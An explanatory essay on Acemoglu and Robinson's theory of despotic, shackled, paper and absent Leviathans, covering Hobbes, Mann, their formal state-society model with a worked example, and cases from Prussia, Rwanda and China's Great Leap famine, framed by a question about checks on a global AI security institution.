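# Despotic, Paper and Absent Leviathans: How the Balance Between State and Society Fails, and What It Implies for a Global AI Security Institution

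## States, societies and the four kinds of Leviathan

In political theory a Leviathan is a state, or any other central authority, strong enough to keep the peace among the people under it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took the name from the sea monster in the Book of Job. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson used the term to sort states by how their power compares with that of the people they govern. They wanted to explain why a few societies have had liberty and most have not.

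Of the four kinds of Leviathan, only the shackled Leviathan is a success. It is a capable state that an organised society holds to account. A despotic Leviathan is a capable state that gives society no say in how its rulers use it. A paper Leviathan has the laws, offices and recognition of a state but little ability to carry out its own decisions. Where the Leviathan is absent, there is no effective central authority, and any order comes from custom.

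### Hobbes's case for a common power

Hobbes lived through the English Civil War and wanted to know how a country could avoid such a collapse. His argument starts with people who have no government. They are roughly equal, in that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everybody else. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel among them. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") for safety, and glory for reputation. Distrust is perhaps the worst of these, because it gives even someone with no wish to fight a reason to strike first. Hobbes counted any period in which people have no assurance against attack as war, even if nobody is fighting. He described life in that condition as "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short", partly because nobody will plant or build what a neighbour can seize.

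Promises do little to keep people safe, Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". A small alliance gives no security, since a few extra fighters can give the other side victory. A large crowd also fails if its members each follow their own judgement, because they will disagree about how to use their strength and get in one another's way. Even a single commander is not enough if the command is temporary, because the allies fall out once the common enemy has gone. Hobbes concluded that people must agree, each with every other, to hand over the right of governing themselves to one person or one assembly, and to accept its acts as their own. He thought a conqueror who gained this position by force would have the same authority.

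Hobbes also thought the sovereign had to be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives two reasons. First, the powers to make law, judge, enforce, tax and wage war depend on each other, so dividing them between separate bodies may lead to paralysis or civil war if those bodies disagree. Second, if government is limited, somebody must decide when it has crossed the limit. If every citizen decides, the disputes never end. If a higher body decides, either that body is also limited and the same problem arises, or it is unlimited and is the real sovereign. Anyone who wants an authority that is both powerful and limited has to answer this argument.

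The evidence on life without states partly supports Hobbes. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who estimated from 27 stateless societies that violence killed an average of more than 500 of every 100,000 people a year, about a hundred times the homicide rate in the United States. But stateless societies varied widely. The anthropologist Carol Ember found that two thirds of the hunter-gatherer societies in her study had war at least every other year, while a tenth had none.

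### The Gilgamesh problem

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that people need a state to escape violence and the fear of it, but they think Hobbes overlooked stateless societies that keep the peace. The Akan of West Africa, for example, did so through customs that settled disputes and punished offenders. Such customs also control whom people obey, whom they marry and where they may go, a restriction Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms.

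Acemoglu and Robinson's larger objection is that nothing in Hobbes's argument makes the common power serve the people who set it up. Nazi Germany had the awe, obedience and administration that Hobbes asked for, and its officials used them to rob and murder. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Gilgamesh problem, after the king in the Sumerian epic. Gilgamesh built the city of Uruk's walls, temples and markets, but he also took its sons and daughters as he pleased. The citizens complained to the gods, who created Enkidu, a double as strong as the king, to hold him in check. The two fought, but then became friends and went off to kill monsters together, which left Gilgamesh unchecked.

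The general problem is how to get a state's protection and services without its abuses. Acemoglu and Robinson read the Epic of Gilgamesh as a warning about checks and balances imposed from above, since two powerful rivals can always come to terms. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a set of slides for a talk at the World Bank, they also ask who would control Enkidu, which is Hobbes's regress again. Their solution is to make society at large responsible for control. This stops the regress because the people are not another officeholder who needs a supervisor, but it raises Hobbes's other worry, that a crowd cannot agree on how to use its strength.

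Acemoglu and Robinson define "society" as everyone outside the elite, and its power as the ability of those people to act together, block what they oppose and constrain their rulers. Acting together is hard because of the collective action problem. Everybody gains if enough people stand up to a bad ruler, but each would rather leave the effort and the risk to others. Revolts and protests occasionally overcome this problem. Elections, assemblies and courts do so more reliably, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson value constitutions despite their criticism of checks and balances. They think a constitutional check works when people outside the government are able and willing to defend it, and does little otherwise.

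State capacity, the other half of the balance, is a state's ability to achieve its objectives, such as enforcing law, settling disputes, taxing, building roads or fighting wars. It depends above all on whether the state has officials in the place concerned, and whether they have the means and motive to do the work. The term applies whatever the objectives are, so an efficient deportation office has high capacity.

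Finally, liberty means the absence of domination, an idea Acemoglu and Robinson take from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another when he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if he never does. Pettit's examples include a wife who would have no redress if her husband beat her, an employee who is afraid to complain and a debtor who depends on a lender's goodwill. Even if the husband is always gentle, his wife has to watch his moods, and on Pettit's account she is not free.

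This definition makes despotism depend on who can control whom, so a capable state with kindly rulers is still despotic if nobody outside the ruling group can hold them to account. Acemoglu and Robinson make this point about China, where they treat the labour camps as a consequence of despotism rather than its defining feature. The definition also lets custom count as a source of domination, so a society can be stateless, peaceful and unfree. Someone who thought of liberty only as freedom from interference would judge some of these cases less harshly.

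### Two meanings of "strong state"

Whether a despotic state is stronger than a democratic one depends on the kind of power being compared. Long before *The Narrow Corridor*, *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguished despotic from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things the state elite may do without regular negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor in principle owned all of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but in practice he could only do this to people he could reach. A modern democratic government can tax income at source, retrieve citizens' records immediately and enforce a decision almost anywhere within the day, but its ministers cannot kill an opponent or take his house at will.

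Mann crossed the two kinds of power to get four ideal types, each with rough historical examples:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions* (2016) that some scholars use "strong state" to mean a state with capacity, while others use it to mean a state that is independent of society. A democracy may be strong in the first sense and weak in the second.

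Mann thought the two dimensions were related in practice. As a state becomes able to do more, it makes more binding rules, and individuals and marginal groups become more likely to experience something like despotism, even in a democracy. Despotic power may also reduce a state's reach. Mann thought this had probably happened in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. One war is thin evidence for a general rule, but Acemoglu and Robinson later make a similar general claim.

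### The diagram

Acemoglu and Robinson draw their theory as a diagram, with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. The vertical axis combines the ability of elites to dominate society with the capacity of state institutions, which Mann treated separately. They also leave out conflicts within society and within the elite, and call this a huge simplification.

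The despotic Leviathan, labelled with China, is towards the upper left, where the state is strong and society is weak. The absent Leviathan is towards the lower right, where society is strong enough to stop a state from forming. It is labelled with the Tiv, a people of Nigeria who had no state before colonial rule. The shackled Leviathan, labelled with the United States and the United Kingdom, lies between them in a band that runs up and to the right, where the powers of state and society roughly match.

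The arrows on the diagram show how societies tend to move. Most early societies start near the lower left, where both state and society are weak. If the state is stronger than society, its rulers use their advantage to weaken society further, and the arrow climbs towards despotism. If society is stronger, people bring down anyone who starts to gather power, and what little central authority there was declines. The diagram is based on a formal model of a contest between the two sides.

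The horizontal axis also combines every kind of social power, although different kinds are good for different things. The Tiv had customs, including accusations of witchcraft, that were very effective at stopping anyone from rising above the rest but would have been of little use for controlling a ruler who had already risen. Acemoglu and Robinson think the Tiv refused a state because they had no good means of controlling one. They call the fear behind this refusal the slippery slope.

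The diagram does not label the paper Leviathan. Its low capacity would put it near the bottom of the vertical axis, close to the absent Leviathan, but it differs from the absent type in its legal form. It has a constitution, ministries, a flag and a seat at the United Nations, and other governments treat it as the authority over its territory, although its officials cannot enforce its laws in much of it. The term comes from the 2016 essay, where Acemoglu and Robinson applied it to many post-colonial states in Africa and Latin America and contrasted it with the "Real Leviathans" of China and Rwanda, an earlier name for the despotic type.

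Legal form does not settle every case, though, and the line between paper and absent Leviathans is blurrier than the names suggest. Lebanon has ambassadors and a seat at the United Nations, but Acemoglu and Robinson still class its Leviathan as absent, because power there rests with religious communities that can each veto what the others want. In a paper Leviathan, the people who control the state act as despots towards everyone else, as far as their limited means allow. In Mann's terms, this is high despotic and low infrastructural power, which he calls "imperial". Mann applied that category to ancient empires, however, while a paper Leviathan depends on a modern idea of what a state should look like.

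### The corridor and the Red Queen

Acemoglu and Robinson call the band in the middle of the diagram the corridor. Inside it, state capacity and society's power are close enough for each to strengthen the other. Outside it, the stronger side pulls further ahead. They chose "corridor" over "door" because entering does not bring liberty at once. A society may spend a long time inside before its state controls violence, before its people can restrain officials, or before old customs become less restrictive for women or the poor. The corridor is narrow because the balance is hard to strike and easy to lose, and some countries have left it. It does not reach the bottom left corner of the diagram, where state and society are both very weak, as among the Tiv. There, people have no institutions that could restrain a new ruler, and the realistic choice is between despotism and no state.

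Acemoglu and Robinson attribute movement along the corridor to the Red Queen effect, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. As the state takes on more, people organise to keep control of it, and because they trust that control, they let it take on still more. In the United States, for instance, several state conventions refused to ratify a stronger federal government until its supporters promised a bill of rights. Cooperation matters as much as rivalry, since officials who want to tax incomes or root out corruption need people to tell them the truth. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a shackled state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued instead that strong institutions have to come first, and that wide political participation without them brings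 instability. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that competition between state and society can go wrong, especially when each side tries to destroy the other.

Hobbes observed that sovereigns, like people without a government, have no common power above them. A global AI security institution, an international body with authority to prevent catastrophic development or use of artificial intelligence, would be such a power in one field. Which of the three failures would it most resemble with too few checks on it, and which with too many?

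## How a contest for power leads to three stable outcomes

The arrows on the diagram come from a mathematical model that Acemoglu and Robinson set out in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022). They wanted to explain why tax revenue is close to half of national income in western and northern Europe but less than a tenth in many countries south of the Sahara. In the model, two countries with identical conditions can end up with very different states because the balance of power between rulers and ruled was slightly different at the start. Most other explanations point to large differences in geography, culture or the history of war. The paper uses "inclusive state" for what *The Narrow Corridor* calls a shackled Leviathan, and "weak state" for an absent one.

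### The contest

The model has two players: society and the elite, which controls the state. The elite has state capacity, s, and society has its own capacity, x. Both capacities range from 0 to 1 and shrink at a constant rate δ (delta) unless each player invests to replace what it loses.

The two sides fight over the country's income, which Acemoglu and Robinson set at 1 in the basic version, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if s is at least x + σ, where σ (sigma) is a random shock that represents everything unpredictable about a conflict. The shock is equally likely to favour either side, so two sides with equal capacity have an even chance of winning. Small shocks are more likely than large ones.

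The contest for power need not involve fighting. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes a variant in which the elite announces a tax rate and producers either pay or resist. The elite sets the rate equal to its chance of winning, and the producers pay.

Investment is costly, and a side whose capacity is below a threshold γ (gamma) faces an extra cost, which grows as its capacity falls further below γ. Acemoglu and Robinson justify the extra cost with the example of British excise taxes. The government could not collect them effectively until it could train, pay, supervise and station officials all over the country, but after that, further capacity was cheaper. They think protest is similar, since it is easier to organise once people have clubs and associations to do it through.

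In the basic version, the players are also short-lived. Each generation invests only for its own conflict, and the next inherits whatever capacity is left.

### The equations of motion

A player invests up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in. What it brings in is a better chance of winning. The size of the improvement is h(s − x), where h is the probability density of the random shock. In words, h measures how likely the shock is to land just where a little more capacity would change the result. Taking the length of a period to be very short, Acemoglu and Robinson get one equation for each side:

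dx/dt = max{ Iₓ( h(x − s) − max{γ − x, 0} ), 0 } − δ

ds/dt = max{ Iₛ( h(s − x) − max{γ − s, 0} ), 0 } − δ

The innermost part of the first equation is h, the benefit of a further unit of capacity, minus a surcharge. The surcharge is γ − x if society is below the threshold and zero if it is above. The function Iₓ gives the rate of investment at which society's ordinary marginal cost equals this difference. The outer "max" keeps investment from being negative, and the equation then subtracts decay. The second equation does the same for the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson allow each side its own threshold, but a single γ keeps the notation short. Both equations apply until a capacity reaches 0 or 1, where it has to stop.

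Because h is symmetric, an extra unit of capacity is worth the same to both sides, whoever is ahead. It is worth most when they are level, because a small effort may well decide the result, so both invest heavily and grow. If one side is far ahead, only an extreme shock could change the result. The weaker side gives up, since a little more capacity would still leave it almost certain to lose. The stronger side then invests less too, because much of its reason for investing was to beat a rival. Economists call this the discouragement effect, after work on races by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in the 1980s. It also appears in models where the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two capacities rather than the difference.

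Discouragement alone would not produce three outcomes, because it reduces the efforts of both sides. The surcharge falls only on a side that is already weak, and turns its decline into a collapse. Without the surcharge, a side with lower costs than its rival could never be stuck at zero, because if the rival found its lead worth defending, the lower-cost side would find it worth contesting.

### Three outcomes and a surprise

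Acemoglu and Robinson prove that there are three stable outcomes if three conditions hold. Level or nearly level sides must gain enough from investing to cover their costs, including any surcharge. A side with the largest possible lead must have no reason to invest further. And the surcharge must be large enough to keep a side at zero from starting again. The outcomes are:

- **Shackled:** x = 1 and s = 1.
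- **Despotic:** x = 0, with s somewhere between γ and 1.
- **Absent:** s = 0, with x somewhere between γ and 1.

An outcome is stable if the two capacities return to it after a small disturbance. Each outcome has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. There may be other points where neither capacity changes, but the slightest disturbance moves the system away from them.

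In the model, the despotic state surprisingly ends up with less capacity than the shackled one. Rulers with no opposition have already won the contest for power, so they stop building capacity early.

The second condition comes close to assuming this result. If luck mattered so much that even a side with the largest possible lead wanted to keep building, the despot could also reach 1 and the difference would disappear. In the basic version, the elite also has no use for state capacity except to beat society, though real rulers want roads and armies for other reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson address part of this in an extension where income rises with both capacities, and the same three outcomes remain under slightly different conditions. As historical evidence for the ranking, they compare taxes in Switzerland and Prussia.

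In the basic version of the model, neither side aims for the shackled outcome. As Acemoglu and Robinson point out, reaching it brings no collective gain because income is fixed. The elite spends as much on maintaining its capacity as a despotic elite would, but wins only half the time. The two sides end up there because neither can safely stop investing in capacity while the other's is so close to its own. The extended version makes the outcome more attractive because both sides' capacities add to the income they divide.

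### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Acemoglu and Robinson's simulation. Let the random shock follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and let γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. At investment rate i, the marginal cost is 0.20 + i for the elite and 0.22 + i for society, so organising is slightly harder for society.

The benefit of another unit is then about 0.80 when the sides are level, 0.67 when the gap between them is 0.3, 0.39 when it is 0.6, and 0.11 when it is 1, the largest possible gap. To hold its capacity steady, a side must invest at a rate of 0.1. Above the threshold, this is worthwhile for the elite if the benefit is at least 0.30, and for society if it is at least 0.32. Below the threshold, the benefit must be larger by the amount of the side's surcharge.

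If both sides start with high and equal capacity, the benefit of investing is 0.80, far above either side's cost, and both capacities rise to 1. If society starts with no capacity, the result is the despotic outcome, in which the elite's capacity settles at s ≈ 0.70, where the benefit is exactly 0.30. Society does not invest because its first unit would cost 0.52 and return 0.30, and the elite wins about 92% of conflicts. The absent outcome is nearly a mirror image, with society at x ≈ 0.68 and the elite at 0. Society's capacity there is slightly lower than the elite's in the despotic outcome only because society's costs are higher.

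With these numbers, a despotic state lasts because society would need a benefit of at least 0.62 to begin growing from nothing. It would have that only if the elite's capacity fell below about 0.36, roughly half its current level. Even then, the elite would be rebuilding much faster than society was growing.

### The same shock, opposite results

Suppose that state capacity suddenly rises by 0.3, for instance because a foreign threat forces the ruler to raise an army. The table shows the effect on two polities, one with a well-organised society and hardly any state, the other with a moderately capable state and a weaker society.

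| Starting point (x, s) | Benefit of a further unit | First movement | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First polity, no shock: (0.6, 0.05) | 0.44 | society grows, state shrinks | (0.68, 0), absent |
| First polity, with shock: (0.6, 0.35) | 0.70 | both grow | (1, 1), shackled |
| Second polity, no shock: (0.2, 0.5) | 0.67 | both grow | (1, 1), shackled |
| Second polity, with shock: (0.2, 0.8) | 0.39 | society shrinks, state grows | (0, 0.70), despotic |

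In the first polity, the elite starts far below the threshold. Its first unit of investment would cost 0.45 for a benefit of 0.44, so it invests nothing, and the little state there is disappears. The shock lifts the elite over the threshold and narrows society's lead to 0.25. Both sides then have good reason to invest, and competition raises both to 1.

Before the shock, the second polity was heading for the shackled outcome. Society was below the threshold, but the state's lead was small enough to make catching up worthwhile. After the shock the lead is 0.6, and society would need a benefit of 0.42 to maintain its strength. It gets only 0.39, so it begins to shrink, which raises its surcharge and widens the gap further. The state's capacity keeps growing for a while, to about 0.84, but as society's strength disappears, the elite lets that capacity fall to 0.70. This is 0.3 lower than it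 would have been without the initial increase of 0.3.

Acemoglu and Robinson call such effects conditional because they depend on which basin a polity leaves and which it enters. They use this idea to qualify the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that "War made the state, and the state made war". On their reading, war helped to build a shackled state in Switzerland, pushed Prussia into despotism and was too weak a force to create a state in Montenegro.

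A change in conditions can have the same mixed effects as a change in the starting point, because it moves the boundaries between the basins. In one simulation, Acemoglu and Robinson made society's capacity more valuable to the economy. This enlarged the absent basin, so some polities that had been heading for a shackled state would now end up with no state.

This kind of explanation risks fitting any outcome, because whatever a war did to a country, one can say afterwards that the country must have been near the right boundary. But Acemoglu and Robinson derive some predictions that could turn out false. One is that, for a given level of social organisation, a stronger state at the start does not always mean a stronger state at the end. In the worked example, if society starts at 0.3, an elite that starts at 0 ends at 0, one that starts at 0.5 ends at 1, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.70.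 Another is that if two polities have equally organised societies and receive the same boost to the state, the one with the stronger state beforehand should be more likely to become despotic. Testing either prediction would require measuring the capacities of state and society before the event and on comparable scales, which is hard for tax offices and village assemblies.

### What patience changes

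So far, the players have considered only the next conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve the model for players who care about the future. The less they care about it, the higher their discount rate, ρ (rho). All three stable outcomes remain if ρ is high enough, but if it is low enough, only the shackled outcome remains, and every starting point leads to it.

Patience matters because the surcharge is temporary. A society with no capacity under a despotic elite could invest heavily, at a loss, until it passed the threshold, and then climb to 1 at ordinary cost. In the worked example, this would permanently raise its chance of winning from 8% to 50%. A generation that fights once and disappears will not make that investment, but a sufficiently patient player will, because a limited period of losses counts for almost nothing against a permanent gain. The same is true of a patient elite facing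 a society that has kept it at zero. At intermediate levels of patience, one of the two lopsided outcomes may disappear while the other remains.

In the numerical example in the 2018 version, Acemoglu and Robinson put the critical discount rate, which is how impatient the players have to be, at 100. At a rate of 30, the arrows on the diagram already look very different. Capacity in the example decays by 0.1 per unit of time, and a discount rate of 100 means that a generation lasts, on average, a hundredth of a unit. In that time, a neglected institution would lose only about a thousandth of the maximum capacity.

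Acemoglu and Robinson reply that impatience is plausible because ruling families die out, rulers fall in battle and rivals conquer their states. These are good reasons for rulers to discount the future, but probably not by that much. A careless king can do far more damage to a tax office in one reign. This does not refute the theory, since other parameter values might give a less extreme threshold, but the three-way split is much better supported for short-sighted players than for players in general.

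Patience works so well in the model partly because the elite cannot attack society's capacity directly. It can discourage people from organising by being far ahead, but it cannot arrest the organisers or close their newspapers. A real society that accepted years of losses to build up its strength would have to do so under a government with strong reasons to stop it.

### What the model leaves out

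Different equations can give a different number of outcomes. *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction* (Kavadar, Demirci and Isik, 2026) uses equations that ecologists apply to two competing species. Each side grows towards a limit, and the other side's strength holds it back. For the values the paper considers, any starting point where both sides have some power leads to the same final balance. Its "corridor" is a stretch of the path to that balance where the two sides stay close in power for a long time, because the forces pulling them to the balance are weak.

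In one example from Kavadar and colleagues, the state's strength is about 0.71 and society's is about 0.61 when the two are in balance, while either alone would reach 1. Competition makes both sides weaker, which is the opposite of the Red Queen effect. Kavadar and colleagues deliberately excluded the values for which one side wins outright, so their result is not evidence that despotic and absent states are temporary. It does show that the three outcomes and the strength of the shackled state both depend on the assumption that a close rival makes people try harder, rather than mainly getting in their way.

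The basic model also differs from the diagram in *The Narrow Corridor* in the bottom left corner, where state and society are both very weak. The book's corridor does not reach that far, but in the model two sides that start with nothing are perfectly matched, so they build each other up until they reach the shackled outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson noticed a related problem. In several historical cases, countries moved directly between despotism and the absence of a state, but in the basic model the shackled basin always lies between the other two.

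They therefore made the added difficulty of gaining strength depend on relative weakness. When both sides are below the threshold, the weaker side finds it harder to gain strength and the stronger side finds it easier. Any small lead then grows, and a polity where both sides start out very weak ends up either despotic or stateless. It seems reasonable that early advantages matter most where there are no institutions, but this is a second assumption, which they added to match cases that the first could not produce.

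A larger simplification, in both the model and the diagram, is to treat the elite as one player and society as another. This largely assumes away the collective action problem, since society weighs the costs and benefits of organising as one person would, which only an organised society could do. The economist Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of *The Narrow Corridor*, argued for studying what happens within the elite and within society, as well as between them. Dixit also wanted Acemoglu and Robinson to address examples that go against their thesis.

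The model has no paper Leviathan, partly because outside powers enter it only as the source of a shock. No foreign government in the model can pay the elite's bills, arm its opponents or recognise it as the lawful ruler of territory it does not control. Another reason is that every stable outcome has at least one strong side. The absent outcome requires a well-organised society, which the elite has given up trying to rule. A paper Leviathan may combine a weak state with a weak society for generations, but in the model that combination cannot last. The equations also leave out legal status, which separates a paper Leviathan from an absent one.

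Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, built a separate model with some of the missing parts. It has two elite blocs instead of one, and they form a unified government only if both agree. Each may refuse because it profits from its own territory, armed men and patronage. Foreign aid makes it easier for them to stay divided. Spruk treats international recognition and actual capacity as separate stocks. Recognition can grow while capacity stagnates, since foreign governments often grant it for reasons that have little to do with how well a country is run. Spruk applies the model mainly to Palestine. In this account, a state can stay weak even without a strong society to hold it back, because its own elites benefit from its weakness.

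## The despotic Leviathan: a strong state that society cannot check

While some elites profit from keeping a state weak, others build a strong one and keep everyone else out of it. Acemoglu and Robinson define the despotic Leviathan by this exclusion rather than by the amount of repression, so a state can remain equally despotic even as it becomes much less brutal. Around 1960, the policies of China's Communist Party caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 2012, its officials held about 160,000 people in re-education camps, where they could keep a person for up to four years without any legal process. The famine caused far more suffering, but China was despotic in both periods because ordinary people could not make the officials stop.

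Despotism in this sense is harder to see than cruelty. A country may be quiet because people are content with their rulers or because they have learned not to object, and the number of prisoners does not always show which. Despotism is also rarely complete, since rulers who face no important check may still let towns and villages run their own affairs.

### How a ruler stops needing consent

Frederick William, later known as the Great Elector, came to power in 1640 in Brandenburg-Prussia, a group of north German territories that the Thirty Years War had devastated. Brandenburg may have lost half its people. He wanted a much better army and needed more taxes to pay for it, so he had to bargain with the Estates, the representative assemblies of his territories. The Estates had power over him because he had to keep returning to them for taxes.

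In 1653 the Brandenburg Estates granted the Elector 530,000 thalers over six years, and in return he exempted the nobility from tax. Acemoglu and Robinson consider it crucial that the Elector, rather than the Estates, would collect the money, because this let him start building his own administration. He won similar concessions from the Prussian Estates, then began to tax without anyone's agreement. In 1655 he set up a war commissariat to handle tax collection and military organisation, and he took away the Estates' militias. The Estates protested bitterly, but by 1659 they had retreated to local business. Attempts to combine against him failed because his men intimidated or arrested the leaders.

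The order of these steps helps explain how the Estates lost their check on the Elector. A grant for several years freed him from having to ask for money every year. Collecting it gave him officials who knew what people owned and who did not depend on the Estates for their posts. Money and officials together gave him soldiers, and since the Estates had none, he then lost nothing if they refused him. In 1653 the Estates may well have thought that they could decline to renew the six-year grant if he behaved badly, but by the time it was due to run out, in about 1659, refusing could do very little to restrain him.

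The tax exemption probably helped too, because it gave the nobles less reason to fight a tax they didn't pay. It also complicates the idea of a contest between state and society. The nobles had a chamber in the Estates, so they began on society's side, but the bargain moved them much closer to the elite.

Frederick William also disarmed his opponents, which no ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can do. Because real rulers can do this, despotism is easier to reach and harder to leave than the model implies.

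His successors kept building up the army. In 1733 they divided the country into recruiting districts of 5,000 households, each with its own regiment, and put at least a quarter of the male population on the rolls. Voltaire supposedly remarked that other states possess an army, while Prussia was an army that possessed a state. Prussia may have taxed less effectively than a shackled state, but it had plenty of capacity for raising an army, which its rulers cared about most.

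### Capacity passes to the next ruler

The people who build an administration have little control over who uses it later. Acemoglu and Robinson trace the efficiency of the Third Reich partly to the Prussian bureaucracy and army, which the Nazis inherited. After the annexation of 1938, the Nazi leadership wanted to expel Austria's Jews, but each person needed papers from many offices and the process was very slow. Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, brought the finance ministry, the tax office, the police and Jewish leaders together in one building as a kind of assembly line. People entered with a business or a bank account and left with only a passport and an order to leave the country within two weeks or go to a concentration camp. About 45,000 Jews left Austria in eight months. Eichmann later coordinated the transport for the murder of Europe's Jews, which involved many similar bottlenecks.

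Acemoglu and Robinson note that development experts would now call his invention a "one-stop shop". The same reform would shorten the wait for a building permit, but by 1938 nobody outside the regime could limit how he used it.

Control of Rwanda's state, which has a long military tradition, has passed between hostile groups twice. Acemoglu and Robinson, drawing on the work of the historian Jan Vansina, recount how a cattle owner called Ndori founded the Nyiginya kingdom there in the 17th century. Ndori lent people cows in return for their support. Neighbouring chiefs called up their relatives when they needed to fight, but Ndori created permanent armies with their own commanders, and these armies soon had their own land and herds. Later kings claimed all the land and cattle. From about 1870 their chiefs made farming families hand over a large part of their crops and spend half their time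 on unpaid work. The chiefs imposed this only on Hutus, so they had to decide who was a Hutu, and a loose word for menials and farmers became a fixed identity.

Hutu politicians overthrew the Tutsi monarchy in the years before independence and kept a very coercive style of government, including forcing farmers to grow coffee and other export crops. In 1994 officials at all levels of this state organised the genocide of the Tutsi. The historian Alison Des Forges showed that they had planned it in advance. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, an army made up mostly of Tutsi refugees, defeated the government that year and has ruled ever since. The country was in ruins, but the legal scholar Filip Reyntjens observed that within two years officials were again running it from top to bottom. He also called Rwanda an army with a state, much as Voltaire had said of Prussia.

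The Front's leader, Paul Kagame, won the 2003 presidential election with 95% of the vote and the 2010 election with 93%. The authorities banned or harassed opposition parties and silenced the press, and some of Kagame's opponents were murdered. Local officials kept files on every resident. A referendum in December 2015 allowed Kagame to run again despite the old term limit. He won about 99% of the vote in both 2017 and 2024, and his current term runs until 2029.

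Acemoglu and Robinson admit that nobody fully understands why the Rwandan state's capacity survived. Joseph Sebarenzi, a former speaker of Rwanda's parliament, thinks a long history of central rule taught people to obey whoever was in charge, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as a hypothesis. The government had been fighting the Front since 1990, so war must also be part of the explanation for the 1994 genocide. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that Kagame's government provides order and some public services and has promoted growth. But they worry that it resettles villagers and tells them what to plant through the same kind of top-down administration that carried out the genocide, and that Rwandans still cannot refuse.

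### A quarter of an imaginary harvest

A despotic state can also kill millions of people when its rulers are trying to make the country rich. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China quickly, and planned to pay for it with heavy levies on the peasants. The journalist Yang Jisheng (杨继绳), in *Tombstone* (*墓碑*), estimated that 36 million people died in the famine that followed. Acemoglu and Robinson say the toll was possibly 45 million.

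One of the worst places was Xinyang, a prefecture of 8.5 million people in Henan province, where at least a million starved between the winter of 1959 and the following spring. Yang interviewed surviving officials and read the records. In the summer of 1959, after a drought, the prefecture's leaders asked each county to forecast its harvest. No county wanted to report the lowest figure, so each went higher than the last, and the first total was 15 billion kilos. Two rounds of revision brought it down to 3.6 billion. Zhang Shufan, the official in charge of agriculture, expected between 1.5 and 2 billion and displeased the provincial leaders by telling them so. The head of one county lost his post for telling the truth. According to a later official investigation, the actual harvest was about 1.63 billion kilos, and the province had based its grain quota on an estimate twice as high.

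Extracts from Yang's book in Facts and Details' *Xinyang Incident* include figures for one commune in the same prefecture, Huaidian, which had 36,691 people.

| Huaidian commune, autumn 1959 | Million kilos of grain |
|---|---|
| Actual harvest | 5.955 |
| Harvest reported by the commune | 23.05 |
| Quota set by the county | 6.0 |
| Grain collected | 5.185 |

The quota was slightly more than the entire harvest. But it was only about a quarter of the harvest the commune had reported, so it may have looked quite moderate to someone reading the reports at the county office.

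Acemoglu and Robinson write that all of Huaidian's grain went to the cities and the party, but by Yang's figures the collectors took 87% of it. That left about 21 kilos a person, little more than a month's food at the normal rate of 17.5 kilos a month. By June 1960, 12,134 people had died, a third of the commune.

### Why nobody corrected the mistake

Officials in Xinyang said that peasants were hiding the missing grain. Anyone who said there was none risked being accused of denying the great harvest. In Huaidian, party cadres beat 3,528 people during the campaign against hoarding, and nearly 1,200 of them died. The searches found little, but this did not discredit the harvest reports, because officials could always say that the grain was well hidden.

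Officials who knew the truth had good reason to keep quiet. The first secretary of one commune knew that a hundred or more people had died in a single day. He set out three times to tell the county but turned back each time because he feared his superiors would label him a "right deviationist". He would have known that such a label could lead to violence. Zhang Fuhong, a party secretary in Guangshan county, had tried to relieve hunger by giving each household its own production quota. According to Zhang Shufan's memoirs, he did this on the orders of his superior, Ma Longshan. When the party line changed, Ma denied responsibility and led the first of a series of beatings. Zhang Fuhong died from them in November 1959.

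Other ways of passing on the news were no safer. A reporter for the state news agency saw corpses along the roads but did not dare to write even a confidential report for the leadership. Post office staff in Guangshan found an anonymous letter to Beijing about the deaths. A clerk remembered that a pockmarked woman had posted it, so the police rounded up and interrogated every pockmarked woman in the area.

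Xinyang was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, found that local officials competed to inflate grain yields and satisfy Mao's wishful thinking about the Leap. An official who overstated the harvest could expect immediate approval, while other people went hungry later. An honest neighbour would look like a failure by comparison. Once most officials were exaggerating, honesty became even more dangerous, and the leaders who had frightened them could no longer find out what was happening.

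Some of the bad news did reach the top, so fear does not explain everything. On 9 April 1959 government staff sent up a table showing that 25.17 million people in fifteen provinces had no food. The Concord Review's *great famine* (2025) quotes Yang's account that Mao asked the provincial secretaries to deal with the problem promptly but believed the crisis would pass in about two months. The leadership kept grain quotas and food exports high. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party conference at Lushan, and Mao turned on him. According to Yang, the campaign against "right deviation" that followed ended eight months of partial corrections.

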